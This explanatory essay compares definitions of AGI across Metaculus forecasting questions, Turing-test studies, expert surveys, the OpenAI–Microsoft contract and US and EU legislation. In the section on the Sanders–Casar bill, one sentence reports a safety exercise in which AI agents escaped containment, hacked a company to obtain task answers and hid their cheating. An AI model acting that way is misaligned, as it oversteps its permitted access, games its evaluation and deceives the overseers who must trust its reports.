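Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is the easier of the two. Its web address still contains the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which is the term its criteria originally defined. A single software system has to do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy:

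- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
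- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous word. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which one is meant, so the reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases.

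On 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted a tally of the criteria for weak AGI in which only the Atari game remained unmet. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

The tally is generous. In OpenAI's own results from 2020, GPT-3 scored just under 90 per cent on the original Winograd sentences and under 80 per cent on WinoGrande, a larger set designed to remove easy clues, so the credit probably belongs to a later model. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, above the 600 that would have been enough in 2016. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than the permitted ten SAT exams. Few people in 2020 expected a general system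 to learn from so much text, and it may now be impossible for any leading model to meet the limit strictly.

The Turing test is also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post, called it the hardest of the four items because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the machine fail. Judges in past Loebner contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, so Metaculus's administrators decided that the criterion meant an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is more demanding than the test GPT-4.5 passed.

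*Montezuma's Revenge* was a famous problem for AI because a player has to climb ladders, dodge a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. A program that learns from rewards by trial and error may never earn any. By 2018 a specialised program called Go-Explore could finish the first level, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, and argued that it met the criterion's original intention, although it struggled with the exact task. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI games suggests that newer models could do better. However, somebody has to run the test and publish the result, and AI companies have little to gain from a score on a 1984 game.

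The question was still open in a list that Metaculus published some time after mid-May 2026. The median forecast was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

### Why one system has to meet every criterion

Both questions require a "unified" system. Without this rule, a programmer could join a chatbot, an exam solver and a game-playing program behind one interface, and the result would pass every test but be no more general than its parts. The system must therefore be able, for example, to explain an exam answer or describe what it is doing in the game. Mollick's tally does not meet this condition, because it combines the successes of three different models.

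The requirement that a system be unified may still be too weak. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous* describes giving GPT-5 extra training on SAT mathematics, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same network would handle all three and could talk about them, so it would count as unified, but the training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. A unified system can therefore still be specialised in a few tasks, and a test designer could rule this out only by adding tasks that the developers did not know about in advance.

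### The "general" question

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, wrote the harder question seven months after the weaker one opened. Its standard is different too, since the tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists four criteria:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine;
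- follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, using suitable robot hardware;
- answer at least 75 per cent of questions correctly in every subject of a large multiple-choice test, and 90 per cent on average;
- solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with one attempt at each.

The wording has changed since Manifold copied it. The March 2026 version of the Metaculus page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires the 90 per cent average but no longer mentions a minimum for each subject. This made the requirement easier to meet and may also have made it fairer, since under the old wording a few faulty questions in one subject could have caused a system that knew the material to fail.

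There are three ways to settle the question: a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system can meet all the criteria, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts. The developers' statement has to address these particular criteria, so a general announcement that AGI has arrived would not be enough.

In about October 2025, the median forecast was August 2027 for the weaker question and October 2033 for the harder one. By the 2026 list, the harder question's median had moved almost three years earlier, to November 2030, while the weaker one's had moved a few weeks later. Rapid progress in AI apparently did little to bring the weaker milestone forward. A likely reason is that its date now depends less on what AI can do than on when someone plays the Atari game under the right conditions and how the administrators interpret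 the rules.

### The Turing test, in five minutes and in two hours

Mollick credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test on the basis of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each game was a Turing test of up to five minutes, in which a judge talked to a person and a machine side by side on a split screen. A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time.

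Some models received only a basic instruction to convince the judge that they were human and some useful facts, such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so this version used GPT-5 instead.

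| System | Chosen as human, 5 minutes | Chosen as human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Judges usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they were not simply guessing. They judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be human more often than they did the actual humans. The same model did about half as well without the persona, although its knowledge and reasoning had not changed, so the test measures acting as well as intelligence.

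The judges' behaviour supports this view. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine sometimes has to hide its abilities to pass. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence was a bigger part of seeming human in 1950, when computers could do much less.

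Barnett's criterion is far more demanding. The test lasts two hours, compared with five minutes for the original games, and a machine would have to remain consistent while handling pictures and sound. Its judges are also supposed to look for weaknesses. Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few of them tried this. The 15-minute results show that the models' success was not just due to the short time limit, but tests lasting hours or using expert judges remain future work.

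A test can also be strict in one respect and lenient in another. A separate Metaculus question requires a conversation of at least two hours, and all the judges and human participants must be experts on AI. But a machine can pass without being as convincing as a typical person, because half the judges need only rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

### A gap of 69 years between two similar questions

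Wording has an even larger effect in surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

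The answers are hard to reconcile. If an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that is better at every task is also better at every occupation, so the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone. The year before, the medians had been 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The task median fell by 13 years between the two surveys, but asking about occupations instead of tasks shifted the median by more than five times as much.

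Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The distinction is sensible in general, since hospitals may take decades to adopt a machine that already works. But the survey told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt, so adoption explains the gap only if many researchers ignored that instruction.

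Another explanation is that people see an occupation as more than a list of tasks. A nurse takes blood pressure, comforts relatives and updates records, and also decides which to do first when three patients call at once. A machine might do each task well when someone assigns it, yet fail at the job. Choosing what to do next is arguably also a task, but survey respondents may not think of it.

The order of the questions may also matter. Researchers considered several particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before estimating the date for all of them, which may have made the obstacles more vivid than the abstract phrase "every task". Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This would make their dates somewhat earlier, but it can hardly account for a gap of 69 years.

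Grace and colleagues did not know which explanation was right. They could find out by giving randomly assigned groups of researchers the same questions and instructions, and varying only whether they think about particular occupations first. The format of a question also affects the answers. Some researchers named the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent. Others gave the chance by a particular year, and their answers tended to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can shift estimates for the same milestone by ten to 15 years.

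### Two forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more detailed definition of AGI, which must be a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

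The panellists predicted when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than directly predicting when it would exist. The median expert gave such agreement an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, assuming it did happen, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The assumption makes the forecast date earlier. If the event has an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50 per cent in 2050 and 75 per cent in 2065, so the date is roughly 2057. This is approximate because it treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast, but a headline that gives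 2050 without the assumption makes the experts sound about seven years more optimistic than they were.

The word "every" also makes the definition hard to meet. Suppose there are 100 occupations and, by some date, a system has a 99 per cent chance of meeting the standard in each. If the chances were independent, its chance of meeting the standard in all 100 would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because progress in one occupation would often help in others. But the last few occupations could still delay the milestone for years after a system had transformed most office work.

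Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives different dates for different milestones. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Erdil also saw about a 20 per cent chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029, in which AI would speed up AI research so much that it soon surpassed every human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50 per cent.

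Patel does not say in his summary whether full automation includes physical work. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil was more specific about remote work. He meant "literally everything" that people can do remotely, and seemed to think automating it was about 30 years away. The change to 2040 looks large, but we cannot tell how large it is without knowing whether both dates refer to the same thing.

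Some forecasters avoid the problem of defining AGI by predicting an economic effect. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote the harder Metaculus question, discussed when economic growth would stay above 5 per cent a year. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected this in the United States between 2035 and 2040, and Erdil between 2055 and 2060. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the more optimistic forecasts, writing in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

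| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" (2026) | one system passes four tests, including an Atari game | September 2027 |
| Patel (November 2026) | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Metaculus, "general" (2026) | one system passes four harder tests, including building a model car | November 2030 |
| Barnett, on Epoch AI's podcast | US growth exceeds 5% a year | 2035–2040 |
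| Erdil (November 2026) | full automation | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | most panellists agree that AI meets the Institute's definition, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | same | 2050 |
| AI researchers (2023) | machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Erdil, on Epoch AI's podcast | US growth exceeds 5% a year | 2055–2060 |
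| AI researchers (2023) | machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

A stricter definition does not always come with a later date. The Institute's experts excluded physical work, allowed the machine to cost five times as much as a person and had seen three more years of progress than the researchers surveyed in 2023. They still gave a later date than those researchers gave for machines that can do every task. The choice of forecasters and the need for a panel to agree evidently matter too. The Metaculus question includes a physical task, building a model car, but requires only a single demonstration, which may be why its date is earlier than those for definitions limited to office jobs.

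### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Sarma and colleagues' April 2026 review for RAND, an American policy research organisation, was drafted mostly by language models. It describes AGI as a family of related concepts, not a single threshold. Some forecasts concern what a system can do in a test, others its use across the economy, and others a transformation of society. These could happen many years apart, so two people can give dates decades apart without disagreeing.

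But the review also found that substantial disagreement remains when people use the same definition and the same evidence. In the table, for example, Barnett and Erdil used the same growth threshold and worked for the same organisation, yet their dates were about 20 years apart. They disagreed about substantive questions, such as how soon AI would handle routine practical tasks. Agreeing on a definition would make disagreements like this one easier to see, but it would not resolve them.

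A shared definition would also let researchers learn who forecasts well. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts to check its methods against. AGI forecasts are especially unhelpful for this, because people may have to wait decades for an outcome and could then dispute whether AGI had arrived.

### Forecasting abilities or economic effects instead

Forecasts of specific abilities can be checked much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about METR's measure of the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete with 80 per cent success. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of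 Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase expected by the end of the year had happened within weeks.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Most of them, including Todd's own, predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This gives some reason to suspect that the Institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 are too late. The evidence is limited because people who underestimate progress on benchmarks may still be right about how long the hardest parts of jobs will take.

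A specific milestone can be hard to observe. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is more precise than AGI and describes something that matters to the company. But no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to use other evidence to infer which option it would choose, as the forecast does with METR's measurements.

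Economic effects have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Government statisticians already publish growth figures for other purposes, and an AI company cannot train a model to score well on them. However, growth has many causes. The American economy grew by about 6 per cent in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic, so a forecast has to specify sustained growth. A war or strict regulation could also keep growth low long after machines could do most jobs. Economic measures are probably the right ones for planning for unemployment or tax revenue, but they could reveal dangerous capabilities too late.

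The "weakly general" question shows that specific tests can make a forecast easier to score without making the result important. Each of its four items was fairly precise, and in 2020 they seemed a reasonable sample of what a general system would do. By 2026 models had met most of them, at least in spirit, but meeting them is weak evidence that a model can do a job.

Metaculus partly remedies this with a series of questions about what will happen after AGI arrives. On the 2026 list, forecasters expected the share of Americans in work to be 39.7 per cent five years after AGI, compared with about 60 per cent in 2025, and world economic growth to be 7.41 per cent a year. Only 28 people answered the first question and 35 the second, so the numbers are rough. But the questions connect the milestone to measurable consequences. If a system meets the criteria for AGI and employment has hardly changed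 five years later, forecasters will learn that the milestone was a poor sign of the changes they expected.

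## AGI definitions in contracts and laws

Much more can depend on the definition of AGI in a contract or law than in a forecast. For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed prison sentences for building a kind of AI that many people would call AGI. Other lawmakers have avoided the term and used measures such as the computing power used to train a system.

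### OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could be measured by number of jobs or by pay, and the two measures can give different answers. Suppose 60 people in a small economy earn $30,000 a year and 40 earn $100,000. A system that could replace only the higher earners would do 40 per cent of the jobs but 69 per cent of the work measured by pay.

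*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it performs a job and the employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI", and would say it had arrived once AI could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

The charter's wording mattered more once it was no longer only a statement of purpose. In July 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI later said that its own board would decide when that had happened. This favoured OpenAI, which could end Microsoft's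 rights by its own judgement. Microsoft could presumably have challenged a hasty decision in court, but a judge would have had to work out what "most economically valuable work" meant.

In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete test the year before. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

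Profit is a strange test of intelligence. A narrow system that only placed advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a general one might earn little if several rivals sold equally good systems and competed on price. The companies could also have disagreed about whether the test was met, because it concerned a forecast of the profits a system could generate, not profits already made. Fletcher and Vu Khan ask whether the AI itself would have to create new economic value, or whether ordinary sales would count. If sales were enough, they suggest, the threshold was in effect a period, perhaps ten years, during which Microsoft could benefit.

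The figure makes more sense as a condition for repaying investors. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early backers everything it had promised them. This favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer end the licence with a scientific breakthrough alone.

The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 whatever happened, and would include models developed after AGI. But three other things still depended on AGI:

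- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies build on its models;
- OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue;
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

If the panel had verified AGI at the start of 2028, for example, Microsoft would have kept the models until the 2032 date but lost its share of new revenue and its access to research methods. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature announcement, but OpenAI still had a financial reason to want AGI verified early, and Microsoft had one to want it verified late. Fletcher and Vu Khan warn that such a threshold may reward delay, ambiguity about what systems can do, or gradual changes in the definition.

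When OpenAI announced the expert panel, it gave no definition of AGI for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the two companies stated that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it had not changed, but they did not disclose the definition.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their arrangement. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and *The Verge* both concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied.

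| Version | Who or what decides whether AGI has arrived | What Microsoft loses if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | the same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | exclusivity, its revenue share and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | nobody | nothing |

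In the final version, Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence, so OpenAI could license its technology to others. Microsoft no longer had to share its own revenue with OpenAI. The agreement capped OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft, but reaching AGI would no longer end them. The companies' obligations now depended on dates and a sum of money instead of a definition of AGI. Five months later, OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived, but this did not change what either company owed the other.

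Fletcher and Vu Khan report that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed in his 2024 lawsuit against the company that GPT-4, GPT-4T and GPT-4o had already achieved a form of AGI. Musk had a reason to argue this, because a licence limited to pre-AGI technology would not have covered the models if he was right. His claim was an allegation, not a court finding, so it did not settle what AGI means in law. GPT-4 later scored 27 per cent in *A Definition of AGI*, and OpenAI was losing money when Musk sued, so a model he claimed was a form of AGI was far from meeting either that paper's definition or the profit test.

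### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The US defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025, contains one of the few legal duties that mention AGI by name. Section 1535 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials and officers. The section, reproduced in full in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" four times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

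DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* had to use an outside definition of AGI. It chose one from the computer company IBM, in which AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". That definition would exclude a system that could do everything except write good jokes. OpenAI's charter requires only that a system can do most economically valuable work.

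The missing definition does limited harm because nothing happens automatically when AGI arrives. The committee has to plan ahead. Its duties include writing a policy for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, studying technologies that could lead to it, assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it, and finding ways to defend against their use of it. The committee must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The section expires at the end of 2027.

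The policy must cover systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, but the wording leaves unclear what date "existing" refers to. If it refers to December 2025, the policy has to cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released nine months later. If it refers to whatever exists when the policy is applied, the policy stops covering each system as soon as somebody builds it.

Two of the committee's other duties concern "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence", another term that the section leaves undefined. One is to develop a strategy for adopting and controlling such systems, including ways for people to override them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, paraphrase both duties as concerning advanced AI and AGI. But general-purpose AI is not the same as AGI, since ChatGPT is general-purpose on any ordinary reading and people still dispute whether it is AGI. The officials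 who write the strategy could treat the terms as interchangeable too, as these careful legal analysts did.

Section 1533 of the same act has a much more precise definition. It requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year within the department, except systems used only for research, development or testing. An official can apply this definition by counting users, but it could miss some of the systems that matter most because, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

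The committee has larger problems than definitions. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy members will delegate the work to subordinates who merely produce the required report. By 30 June 2026, almost three months after the deadline for setting it up, they had found no public evidence that the committee existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce it, though, so it may have met the deadline. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) records a more ambitiously titled proposal, made in July 2025, for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the same department.

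### A proposed ban on superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, the day ARC Prize published Astra's scores, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text of the legislation.

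"Superintelligence" usually means AI that goes well beyond human abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, applies the word much more broadly, to any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. IBM's standard for AGI is higher because it requires matching people at any task, so the bill could ban a system as superintelligence before it meets IBM's definition of AGI.

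The definition had changed by the time they unveiled the bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

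The change affects which systems count as AGI. Suppose there are 100 tasks. A system that exactly equals people on all of them would meet the earlier definition but not the later one, because it never beats anyone. A system that beats people on 40 tasks and fails the rest might also meet the earlier definition, since 40 different tasks could be a broad range, but it would not meet the later one.

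The phrase "domains or tasks" causes another difficulty. If 60 of the 100 tasks involve mathematics and programming, a system that excels only at those two subjects beats people at most tasks but in very few domains. The word "or" suggests that such a system would meet the definition. The later definition also resembles the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, though the charter also requires them to be highly autonomous. The sponsors therefore want to ban something very close to what OpenAI says it is trying to build.

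### Whether the ban would reach existing systems

Under the definition in the summary, existing systems would probably qualify. Astra can write programs, solve research-level mathematics problems and learn unfamiliar games quickly. Its failures at other tasks would not exempt it, because a broad range of tasks need not include every task. The rule about easy modifications also matters, because Astra did far better at the ARC-AGI games when testers used software that let it keep its reasoning between moves. This required no retraining, so it would reasonably count as an easy modification.

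The answer is less clear for the bill itself, because it depends on the tasks counted and the people the system is compared with. Astra beats average adults at most university exams, as did several earlier models. But it may not beat competent employees at most tasks in an ordinary working week, since its successor did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The news reports include no list of tasks that would settle the matter.

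Such uncertainty is a serious problem in a criminal law. Sanders and Casar proposed a "corporate death penalty" for companies that broke the ban and prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals, which they compared with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Someone who builds a nuclear weapon knows what it is, but a company may learn that a model beats people at most tasks only after training it. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, so a prosecution under the ban would probably begin with an argument about the definition.

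The bill could also cover existing systems because of specific abilities they have. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for regulators to watch for. If having one of these abilities were enough for a ban, some current models would be at risk of one. Axios describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

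The bill's temporary pause uses a clearer criterion, applying to work on systems whose training takes at least 10^25 computing operations. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, so the pause would cover work on the kind of system that companies have been building for years. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

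The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Politicians' use of the word "superintelligence" does not settle its meaning either. In the same week, President Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

A Senate bill from September 2025 describes superintelligence more narrowly. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill's evaluation programme would have to examine systems that can work for long periods without supervision, think at least as well as people in most domains, and might alter themselves to evade human control. The requirement to match human cognition again makes this superintelligence much like AGI, but the other two conditions are closer to the reasons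 people worry about such systems. Misclassifying a system would also have milder consequences, because one that met all three conditions would face an assessment rather than an outright ban.

### Rules that avoid the term AGI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" instead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies must also be able to build the model into a variety of products. The definition expressly includes models trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, but does not require this method. In self-supervision, the data itself provides the right answers, as in next-word prediction.

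This definition still depends on generality, in the sense of breadth, but it does not compare the model with people. Regulators therefore don't need to decide which people or which human tasks to use as the standard, and a model can qualify long before anyone calls it AGI. They still have to decide how much generality is significant. In 2025 the European Commission suggested that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission treats computing power only as evidence of generality, so a model trained only to transcribe speech would not qualify even if it exceeded that figure, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

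A second threshold determines which models face stricter rules. All providers of general-purpose models must supply certain documentation. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A company can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold. These exceptions make the threshold less rigid, but they also bring back some judgement.

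California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's stricter rules and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, but not under California's law. Schwab and colleagues estimate that no model by France's Mistral AI or Canada's Cohere has reached California's threshold.

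Schwab and colleagues examined rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most of the definitions were in guidance and strategy documents, where, as the researchers observe, precision matters least.

A law doesn't need such a definition if it regulates what people do rather than what a system is. A ban on fraud applies whether the fraudster uses a language model, a telephone or a forged letter. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions dealt with people's use of a system nearly four times as often as with what the system could do. But under such laws the authorities usually have to wait until someone causes harm. Rules about the model itself can apply earlier, but none of the jurisdictions outside the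 EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

The main legal definitions and their consequences compare as follows:

| Source | Term | Main condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 of the US defence act | AGI | none given | planning and a report |
| US Senate bill of 2025 | artificial superintelligence | autonomous, matches people across most domains and may modify itself to evade control | government assessment |
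| Sanders–Casar summary | artificial superintelligence | matches people across a broad range of domains or tasks | permanent ban |
| Sanders–Casar bill | artificial superintelligence | beats people in most domains or tasks | permanent ban |
| EU AI Act | general-purpose AI model | significant generality and a wide range of tasks | documentation, with stricter rules above 10^25 operations |
| California's 2025 law | frontier model | more than 10^26 operations | duties concerning catastrophic risks and serious incidents |

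The two Sanders–Casar definitions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. Apart from that criterion, the strictest consequences in the table depend on some of the least precise conditions.

### How definitions affected advice in a crisis

Governments may also have to decide what to do about AGI before any law defines it. In 2024 the research organisation RAND ran exercises in which participants advised an imaginary US president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold, which it claimed was AGI, and wanted government support.

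The participants had to judge whether these claims were true and decide what would follow if they were. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

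This is a practical example of the illusion of agreement that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe. Everyone in the room could agree that AGI was near and still expect very different things to happen next. Telling the president only that "China will have AGI in a year" would leave out the information the advice depended on.

However, the exercises do not show that the definitions caused the differences. RAND did not assign the definitions, so participants who already wanted a race with China may have favoured one that made AGI sound decisive. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same scenario with different definitions. They might tell one group that the company's system could do most office work, and another that it could design new weapons without help. If the groups' advice still differed in the same way, the definition would be at least part of the cause.

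Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable advantage. This is a better question than whether a system is AGI, because officials could break it into narrower questions, such as how soon a rival could copy the system, how many copies the available chips could run, and what those copies could do for an army or a laboratory.

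### Computing power, dangerous abilities and generality

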